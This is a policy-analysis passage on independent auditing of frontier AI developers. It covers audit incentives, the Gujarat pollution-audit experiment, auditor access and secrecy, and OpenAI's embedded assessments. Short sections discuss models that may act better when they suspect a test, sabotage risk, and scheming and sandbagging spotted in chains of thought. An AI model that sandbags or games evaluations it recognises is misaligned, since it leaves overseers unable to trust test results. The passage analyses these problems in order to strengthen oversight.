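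The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card, a document describing the models and their risks, that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. It ran new analyses, clarified the paper describing the work and reported some results more fully. Its rate of correction was lower than Google's 18 out of 21, but these recommendations were harder to carry out and concerned larger dangers. The review improved the evidence behind the irreversible decision to release the models, though it isn't clear that any plausible finding would have stopped the release.

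In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's first report on the risk that one of its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not zero, so the report's conclusion stayed the same. The review did show readers which supporting arguments METR found less convincing than Anthropic did.

METR's test of GPT-5 shows how reviewing documents can support model testing. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model, which OpenAI answered. The answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. For instance, a company knows whether it has trained a model in a way that hides the model's reasoning, but a tester can't tell from outside.

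In all these cases the developer invited the reviewers, so outside scrutiny may look easier and more welcome here than it would be if the law required it.

### When a model suspects a test

A growing weakness of model tests is that a model may behave better when it suspects a test than it would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, one model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

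Suppose testers run 500 trials and never see the model sabotage its work. If the model behaved naturally throughout, they could be 95% confident that it sabotages less than 0.6% of the time. But if it behaved well on purpose in the 96% of trials where it suspected a test, only the other 20 trials would be informative, and the testers could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%.

In the worst case, a model changes its behavior because it suspects it is being tested. But a model can consider that possibility and act no differently, and the Institute's figure doesn't show that this one changed its behavior. Testers can also make their tests more realistic or study a model's internal workings. Still, the trend is unfavorable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report from the Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts about how AI systems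 may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

Audits of a company's practices suffer less from this problem. Whether an engineer read an alert, or a manager approved a release before the tests were finished, doesn't depend on what the model believes. This is a fairly good argument for compliance audits, and a stronger one as tests become less reliable. People also behave better when they expect an audit, but an auditor can read messages from the months before it.

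But many of a company's procedures consist of running tests and acting on the results. If the tests mislead the company, an auditor who confirms that staff ran them on time will pass the error on. Auditors of practices should therefore ask how the company deals with models that recognize tests. They could check whether it:

- records how often a model mentions that it may be in a test
- compares behavior in tests with behavior in real use
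- stores logs where the model can't change them
- treats a clean result as weaker evidence when the model suspected a test

### A study that could settle the question

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so a study would have to measure broken safety commitments and failed controls, and estimate both parts of the formula.

To estimate how many problems auditors miss, a regulator could have two teams audit the same developer without talking to each other. Suppose one team finds ten problems, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. If the teams work independently and all the problems are about equally easy to find, the total is roughly 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. The teams found 14 between them, so both missed about six. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy problems, so the true total is probably higher. With the developer's consent, the regulator could also plant a few errors,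 such as a missing approval, and count how many each team reports.

Researchers could use a randomized trial to learn what audits change. Suppose 12 developers each had 40 checkable commitments, for a total of 480. In the first year, auditors would examine a random half of each developer's commitments, without the developer knowing in advance which half. In the second year, a new team would check all 480 without knowing which ones had been audited. If developers had broken 48 of the 240 unaudited commitments but only 24 of the 240 audited ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. Repeating the trial for several years would show what a third or fourth audit adds.

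The trial could understate the benefit, because a developer that expects an audit may also improve on the commitments that aren't audited. Comparing developers that start yearly audits at different times would help correct for this, though a dozen companies are too few for a precise answer. Even so, if audited commitments fared no better than the rest, and two teams kept missing most of each other's findings, the case for yearly audits as a way to reduce risk would be very weak.

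The EU could try this first on online platforms, which are already audited. Google alone has 352 obligations to divide at random. The timing would be good because the European Commission began collecting evidence for its evaluation of the Digital Services Act in December 2026, as announced in *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

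## Who audits, who pays them and by what standards

An auditor who reports serious problems may lose the client. This conflict of interest arises wherever a company picks and pays its own auditor, as developers will in Illinois, and repeat business makes it worse. If an audit firm makes $200,000 in profit on a $1 million annual audit and expects to return for nine more years, a harsh report puts $1.8 million of future profit at risk. With continuous review at $5 million a year and the same profit margin, $9 million is at risk.

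A company can put pressure on auditors without threatening them. Other auditors of online platforms could see that X hired a new auditor after FTI Consulting's negative opinions. The pressure is greater when the auditor also does consulting work for the company. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues, so Andersen had more than its audit fee to lose. It also audited work it had helped design.

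AI evaluators also depend on developers for access. Until now, developers have mostly decided who may test a model before release, so even a nonprofit that takes no fee has a reason to soften its report if it hopes to test the next model.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes from Indian factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured their air and water pollution on three visits and reported to the regulator.

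Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Despite these rules, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

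The study covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire this kind of auditor. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
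3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The new system made such false readings 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

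The plants also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate in standard deviations shrinks by a third to nearly a half when the researchers limit the influence of a few extreme readings.

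The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants probably responded most to honest reports because they expected serious penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases just above the limit.

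Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. They think the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no re-checks could keep the extra money, and re-checks alone would still let plants look for a lenient auditor. Gujarat kept the central idea and, according to J-PAL, has used software since 2015 to assign auditors at random across the state, with plants paying a fixed price.

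### How far the result carries over to AI

The Illinois audit resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one. The developer chooses and pays a competent auditor, and nobody is assigned to repeat any of the work. Illinois also lacks two safeguards that Gujarat's old system had: a limit on how many years in a row an auditor could audit the same client, and a certificate that a dishonest auditor could lose.

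But AI auditors probably won't start out as dishonest as the auditors in Gujarat did. Several come from nonprofits that exist to reduce AI risks, and a false report on a famous company would attract far more attention than one on a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reputation to protect, though they note that this hasn't been enough to keep auditors honest in American finance. Better incentives might therefore improve AI audits less than they improved audits in Gujarat.

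The re-checks would also be harder to copy in AI auditing. Two engineers can measure the same pollutant in the same chimney, and two AI auditors can likewise check whether a developer ran a promised test. But the auditors may disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is adequate, and paying them to agree would encourage each to guess what the other will say. Re-checks and accuracy bonuses therefore suit compliance audits much better than adequacy assessments.

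Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of its experiment with random assignment. But if only three firms can audit a frontier developer and one has a conflict of interest, the draw is between two. Random assignment is still worthwhile, because its main benefit is that the developer can't replace an auditor it dislikes.

The effect on safety is the least certain. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a plant, whereas Illinois can seek a few million dollars from companies that earn billions. More honest audits in Illinois might produce better reports without changing the companies' behavior much.

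### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Where it is in use or proposed | Weakness when there are few clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay tied to results | Buying a clean report | Illinois; EU platform audits | The auditor still wants next year's contract |
| Cap on income from one client | Dependence on one developer | Financial auditing | A specialist firm can't find enough clients |
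| Rotation | Familiarity and habit | EU platform audits, after ten years | There may be nobody to take over |
| Cooling-off period | Auditors hoping for a job with the client, or judging former colleagues | US financial auditing | It excludes many of the few experts |
| Assignment by the state | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Gujarat; California's AB 1; part of ARI's plan | Officials may choose badly or for political reasons |
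| Levy on developers | Direct payment by the client | Proposals only, for AI | Somebody has to control the money |
| Overseer of auditors | Careless or dishonest work | US financial auditing; the FRONTIER Act | The overseer needs scarce experts too |

A cap on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client is hard to apply when there are few developers to audit. Regulators of financial auditors typically start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. To stay below 15%, an AI audit firm with no other work would need at least seven clients of equal size. A dozen developers with one auditor each could support only one such firm, because two would need 14 clients.

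Large accounting firms would meet the cap easily because they have thousands of other clients. But they would have to subcontract much of the technical work to specialists, who would still depend on a few developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher cap, and that audit firms could take on work outside frontier AI.

Long cooling-off periods have a similar drawback. Many of the people who best understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer, and many own shares that they can't sell quickly because the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. They would bar lead auditors from owning a direct stake in the developer and require everyone else on the team to disclose any stake they hold. This seems a reasonable compromise for a few years, if the lead auditor understands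 the work well enough to challenge it.

Rotation did little in Gujarat, where auditors still filed false reports despite a three-year limit on working for the same client. A new auditor chosen by the client has the same reason to please it as the old one. Changing auditors every year would also waste a lot of effort, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year for complicated clients.

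If a levy funded audits, an auditor's income would not depend on the client's approval. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. The Forum's involvement would make the fund easy to set up, but the Forum represents the companies under review. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* would bar AI companies from evaluators' boards and keep any evaluator from relying on a single funder. Insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, could also pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence yet on which payment model works best.

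The model for an overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created. It registers the firms that audit public companies, sets standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Public companies pay most of the levy that funds it. Its inspectors still find many poor audits, so an overseer doesn't guarantee good work, but without one nobody would know how common poor audits are.

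Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could repeat some audits with the same access as the original auditor. It would pay more than government does, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of board seats. If there were a dozen audits a year, repeating a fifth, as in Gujarat, would mean only two or three, which is affordable. Auditors wouldn't know which ones the overseer would choose.

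The FRONTIER Act's licensing of verifiers comes closest to this in the United States. PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, says the bill also has conflict-of-interest rules and would make the Government Accountability Office monitor whether the market has enough capacity. But developers would still choose their verifiers. AB 1 would take away that choice, an approach the Gujarat evidence supports.

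For a market this small, the best arrangement is probably an auditor assigned by the state for a fixed term of about three years and paid a flat fee from a levy, with a real chance that someone repeats the work. No current AI law combines all of these.

### Who could do the work

Experts on frontier models and experts on auditing mostly work for different organizations. Brundage and colleagues published the staff estimates below in January 2026.

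| Organization | Relevant work | Published size or experience |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests of dangerous capabilities, reviews of companies' risk reports | About 21 to 50 staff |
| Apollo Research | Tests for deception by models | About 15 to 20 staff |
| SecureBio | Tests of biological risks | Several assessments before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testing of models | More than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year |
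| US federal testing center (then called CAISI) | Government testing of models | Far fewer resources than the UK institute |
| EY, KPMG, BDO and FTI Consulting | Compliance audits of online platforms | Audits of companies such as Google, TikTok and X |

Perhaps a few hundred people, including government staff, worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Other specialists, such as Irregular, FAR.AI and Gray Swan, test security or try to break models' safeguards. Most of these groups examine models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture and no established practice for assessing its internal processes. Assessing such processes is much of what an Illinois auditor has to do.

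Accounting firms can review committees, records and approvals, but they may not notice that a technical test was badly designed. The obvious solution seems to be a joint team of accountants and technical specialists, which the Illinois act allows. The same specialists could work for several lead auditors, though a shortage of biology testers, for example, would delay all of those auditors.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. That standard is demanding for a compliance audit, where much of the work is comparing records with promises, but more reasonable for an adequacy assessment.

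### The standards so far

AEF-1 is the closest thing to a standard for frontier AI evaluators. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, RAND and five other organizations founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, evaluators choose their own methods, and their payment may not depend on the results. They must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. They also state what they examined, what access they lacked and what the developer wouldn't let them publish. SecureBio already follows practices that expand on AEF-1.

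AEF-1 lets readers judge how independent a test was. It doesn't settle how many approvals an auditor should sample or how serious a broken promise must be before it counts as a material deviation.

Governments have begun to add guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) for third-party evaluators. Individual institutes have published shorter advice, which UK AISI summarizes. Canada's institute recommends openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but not about details that could help attackers. France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time to start by identifying which results would matter for a decision.

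The Frontier Model Forum (2025) has described how its member companies use outside assessments, and OpenAI has published recommendations for testing models that use tools and work through many steps. Their technical advice is useful, but the companies under review shouldn't decide what counts as a good audit.

Auditors also have a general standard, ISAE 3000, for reviewing matters other than past financial accounts. It covers the structure of a review, including the separate roles of the company, the person who commissions the work and the auditor. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that this structure suits AI and only the AI-specific content is missing. BABL AI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI audits, but accounting firms have used ISAE 3000 for EU platform audits. An Illinois auditor could plausibly treat ISAE 3000 as a "generally accepted"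 standard.

The lack of established criteria is the harder problem. An auditor using ISAE 3000 needs criteria to assess the company against, and in Illinois these will come mainly from the developer's own framework. California's working groups may produce better criteria.

Accreditation of auditors is less advanced. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, but meeting them doesn't show that a body can assess catastrophic risks. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program for frontier AI auditors, with several grades and separate endorsements for specialties. For now, the main penalty for auditors who do careless work is damage to their reputation.

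### Is it still true that no auditors or standards exist?

NetChoice's claim that neither auditors nor standards exist was an exaggeration in June 2026 and is harder to defend now. Specialists have tested models and reviewed risk reports at leading developers, accounting firms have completed similar compliance audits of online platforms, and both groups can work from written standards. About a dozen compliance audits a year should be possible by 2028. If each took six people three months, they would take about 18 person-years in total.

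NetChoice's view of audit quality is more accurate. No frontier developer has completed a recurring audit under a law, and no regulator has inspected one. Without shared rules on evidence, the first audits may also be hard to compare.

Continuous review would need far more people. An illustrative team for one developer might have 15 people, including eight resident evaluators, four specialists in fields such as biology and hacking, and three engineers to run the monitoring.

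| | 12 developers | The five or so largest |
|---|---|---|
| People needed | 180 | 75 |
| Replacements each year, with three-year terms | 60 | 25 |
| Yearly cost at $400,000 per person | $72 million | $30 million |

Each company could easily pay $6 million a year, but finding enough auditors would be much harder. METR and Apollo Research had at most about 70 staff between them in early 2026, fewer than this plan would need for just the five largest developers. Many of the few hundred people in the field work for governments or do research that auditors rely on. Moving them into permanent posts at developers would leave fewer people to invent better tests.

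Brundage and colleagues similarly concluded in January 2026 that outside organizations could probably cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but couldn't immediately meet demand for the highest ones. It therefore makes sense, even apart from cost, to start continuous review with the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act would. If a law required it of every developer at once, many reviewers would probably be unable to challenge a developer's engineers.

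### Signs of readiness by 2028

Job titles and new audit firms would be weak evidence that the profession is ready, because a legal deadline will produce both. Better evidence would include:

- at least four unrelated audit teams that have each completed a full audit of a large developer
- two teams that examine the same developer separately and find most of the same serious problems
- a public standard that explains how much to sample and which deviations to report
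- an overseer that has repeated some audits and can remove an auditor who did poor work
- auditors who have published serious criticism of a developer and kept their posts

Prices would also help show whether auditors are doing the work. In Gujarat, fees below the cost of the measurements were a sign that they weren't. If developers can buy a full audit in 2028 for $100,000, a third of the lowest estimate for even a limited AAL-1 review, either automation has made audits much cheaper or auditors are skipping most of the work.

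The first evidence should come sooner, from the six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors by the end of December 2026. If all six choose the same one or two firms, the market will start with very little competition. If they choose six different auditors but none has safety specialists, the shortage of such specialists will be as serious as the trade associations feared.

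## What auditors must see and how secrets are protected

An auditor who can only use a developer's public chatbot will learn almost nothing that the developer wants to keep secret. Reading the training code and questioning the engineers would reveal much more, but a thief could then get that information by stealing the auditor's laptop. Developers therefore tend to offer less access than auditors want, and each limit prevents auditors from reaching some conclusions.

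### What each kind of access makes possible

| Access | What an auditor can conclude | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | How the product answers the requests the auditor tried | Little beyond what customers see |
| Versions without safeguards | How much help the model could give if its safeguards failed | Dangerous answers |
| Model internals, including raw reasoning | Whether the model seems to hide abilities or intentions | Weights and training methods |
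| Internal documents | Whether the company followed its own procedures, and what managers knew | Plans, trade secrets and possible evidence for lawsuits |
| Staff interviews | How people really make decisions | Almost anything an employee knows |
| Records of computing use | Whether the company trained models it didn't disclose | Research priorities |

Suppose a model refuses 998 of 1,000 requests for help with a pathogen. An auditor with ordinary access could report that the safeguards mostly hold, but couldn't tell how much the model knows about the pathogen, which is what matters once someone gets around the safeguards. For this reason, OpenAI has given outside testers in biology and hacking access to its models both with and without safeguards. It has also let several organizations read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI says this helped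 them spot cases of scheming and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Documents and interviews work best together. An auditor might read in a decision log that a committee approved a release, and learn from an interview that the committee met for only ten minutes, without its only biologist.

Auditors can use computing records to detect models that a company has not disclosed. A company with 100,000 chips has about 876 million chip-hours a year. At the speed assumed earlier for training costs, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. If the records account for 90% of the company's chip-hours, the remaining 88 million would be enough for a secret run of that size. If they account for 95%, the remaining 44 million would be too few, though the company could still use them to train a fairly capable model. Brundage and colleagues consider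 this accounting technically difficult, and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take the company's word for how it used its computers.

### Leaks and how to prevent them

Stolen weights are the worst leak because the developer can't get them back. But auditors rarely need to take weights away, since they can run their tests on the developer's own computers. It is harder to keep auditors from carrying knowledge between companies. A few organizations assess several rival developers, and an evaluator who learns at one company that an expensive training method failed will still know that when assessing the next. Privacy rules also limit access to certain datasets, and export controls may keep foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information, which shrinks an already small pool of experts.

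Each of the usual protections has a cost for the auditor.

| Protection | What it mainly guards against | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Review on company premises | Copies leaving the building | Travel and waiting; the company sees who asks for what |
| Limits on notes and copies | Leaks of documents | Less evidence to support a disputed finding later |
| Monitored devices | Theft, and leaks that nobody can trace | The company may be able to follow the auditor's reasoning |
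| Split teams | One person learning everything, or carrying secrets to a rival | Nobody sees how the problems fit together |
| Secure computing environments | Theft of weights | Slow setup; unproven on large systems |
| Redaction | Rivals and attackers learning from the public report | Readers can't judge the evidence |
| Exemption from public-records law | Rivals and attackers getting the report from officials | Fewer outsiders can check the audit |

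Most of these measures come from other industries. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may study a competitor's prices and contracts in an isolated "clean room". Its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

Splitting an audit team to protect secrets has the largest hidden drawback, because auditors who each see only part of the evidence can miss how serious their findings are in combination. Suppose one auditor finds that a model can give real help with a pathogen, and another finds that the company doesn't log who copies the model's weights. Each might report a moderate problem, even though the two together are an emergency. A lead auditor who read both reports would notice this, but would then hold all the secrets that the split was meant to keep apart.

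Secure computing environments may eventually offer a better compromise. An auditor could run a test inside a protected part of a chip without seeing the model's weights, and the developer wouldn't see the questions, which it could otherwise use to train the model to pass. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small models that no customer used.

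Dangerous technical detail needs tighter handling than ordinary trade secrets. A report that explains how to get past a biology filter would help attackers even if every competitor ignored it. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which would give a developer time to fix problems before the assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers already give software makers time to fix flaws, often up to about 90 days. The delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less for a finding that the company broke a promise, since publishing that helps no attacker.

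### Audit findings in court

Lawyers worry as much about what an audit finds as about leaks. Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a client keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. A company might have its lawyers commission a rehearsal audit and try to keep the result confidential, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had helped commission it. A developer also can't use privilege to keep the main findings of an Illinois audit secret, because it has to publish a redacted copy.

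Fear of lawsuits can make an audit less useful, because engineers may write less down and lawyers may insist on sitting in on every interview. Legislators could reduce the problem by borrowing a rule from aviation. In the United States, lawyers in a lawsuit for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, though they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI audits would probably make developers more open, but people injured by a model would have to prove again what the auditor had already found, usually with far less access. The rule seems more justified for voluntary audits than for compulsory ones, because developers can refuse a voluntary audit that looks too risky.

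### Short visits and standing access

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, a total of at most 18 person-days. Apollo Research has since agreed to place a team of six inside the company for four months, or roughly 500 person-days. If the risk of a leak depended only on the time outsiders spend inside, it would be almost 30 times greater for Apollo's placement.

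An auditor on a short visit has a strong reason to copy everything that might matter later, while a resident auditor can go back and look again. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, argues that working inside a company allows evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls. It also calls for them to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A developer that already trusts a thousand researchers with its secrets adds little risk by admitting six auditors under the same rules.

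Long-term evaluators learn what the company plans to build next, which visiting evaluators mostly don't. A rival would value those plans more than an old test result. A cooling-off period before long-term evaluators assess a competitor would reduce the risk of a leak.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends settling the level of access in advance. Evaluators would see as much as the employees who do similar risk assessments, or as much as senior alignment researchers where appropriate. This standard is useful because an auditor can check whether it is met. For example, if the company's own biology team can read a log and the auditor can't, the company has to explain why.

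### What OpenAI's assessors may see

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company named its first four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

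The nonprofit lab Transluce published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work on site for six weeks starting in early December, using OpenAI's devices, and will take no payment. They can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff in advance, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

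According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's terms prevent it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't access the logs, Apollo can't tell readers about the monitor. It can tell them that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions.

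The right to describe such limits is still worth having, because it lets readers discount a reassuring conclusion if the company held back a lot of evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

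Critics want assessors to have broader access to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't an approved contact approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

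These terms are better than the ones OpenAI offered before. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said outsiders needed its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and that it had the final say over what its own reports included. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, apart from the redactions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Some of the most serious risks arise before release, so the public may not see results for the models that most need outside scrutiny.

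### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. The two sides give very different accounts of why the three were dismissed.

OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and didn't link them to METR or to the Hugging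 Face break-in.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. The letter also said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

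Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled. A company must be able to dismiss someone who gives away secrets, and an employee can share too much with an evaluator while trying to do the job well. But if Korbak's account is accurate, any auditor faces a serious problem, because employees who don't know what they may say will say as little as possible. They may be just as cautious if OpenAI's account is accurate.

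The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI didn't stop working with METR, and chose it as an assessor less than six weeks later. The November terms are narrower than Altman's promise, though nothing public shows that the dismissals caused this.

Written rules would protect both the developer and the auditor. Before an audit starts, they could agree on what each contact may share, who decides doubtful cases within a day, and where staff record what they handed over. California's whistleblower law probably doesn't protect an employee who shares information with a private evaluator, since it covers reports to officials and to certain people inside the company but doesn't mention private evaluators. Legislators could extend it to cover anything an employee tells an auditor the company is legally required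 to hire.

### Who should read the full report

Suppose an auditor finds that a certain style of question gets past a model's biology filter 30% of the time. The full report would include the questions. The board, the regulator and the public all have some claim to know about the problem, but they don't all need the same details.

The board has the simplest claim to an auditor's full findings, because directors can order a fix. They also already have access to the company's secrets, so telling them adds little risk. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says this committee "supposedly" has an effective right to halt a model's release. But if only directors see the findings, they can ignore bad news without outsiders knowing, so others should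 see them too.

A regulator can compare several developers and punish a broken promise. If it sees the unredacted report, it can also judge whether a company redacted a passage to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment. It is unclear whether Illinois officials will get the full version. Cooley says the developer must give them the audit report, and lists this separately from publishing a redacted copy, while DLA Piper finds no express right to an unredacted one. Legislators should make that right explicit. Government offices leak and attackers target them, but officials could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive pages at the developer's premises, as auditors do, and keeping only their own conclusions.

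The public bears much of the risk, and independent researchers sometimes notice what auditors and officials miss. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs of its July incidents and called its response "insufficient" when the company didn't release them (Casar, 2026). Raw logs of a successful cyberattack could teach others how to repeat it, so publishing them in full would be reckless until OpenAI had removed the attack methods and any passwords. The company could still show the logs to vetted researchers who have no ties to it.

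In the biology example, the board and the regulator should see the questions. The public should learn that the filter failed 30% of the time on one kind of attack, when the developer fixed it and who confirmed the fix. If the developer and the auditor disagree about a redaction, an independent person should decide, because a developer with the final word will be tempted to remove findings along with secrets.

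### Evidence that deep access is safe

It will take years before a record without leaks is good evidence that embedded teams keep secrets safe. If four teams finish without a leak, each team's chance of a leak could still be as high as about 50%, at 95% confidence. After 100 teams without a leak, it would be below about 3%. Even then, that limit would apply only to leaks that somebody noticed.

Developers could learn faster by testing the protections directly. They could hire security specialists to try to steal files from auditors' devices, or give each auditor a slightly different copy of a harmless document and watch for one to appear elsewhere. They should run the same tests on their own employees. If auditors leaked no more often than employees with similar access, security would be a weak reason to give auditors less access.

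Such tests should also measure how much the restrictions hide. A developer could plant a few known problems, some in released models and some in internal ones, and see how many an embedded team finds and how many it is allowed to publish. The OpenAI pilots will give some early evidence in 2027, because Transluce has promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. If most refusals concern internal models or conversations with staff, outsiders will know which of Transluce's conclusions to trust least.
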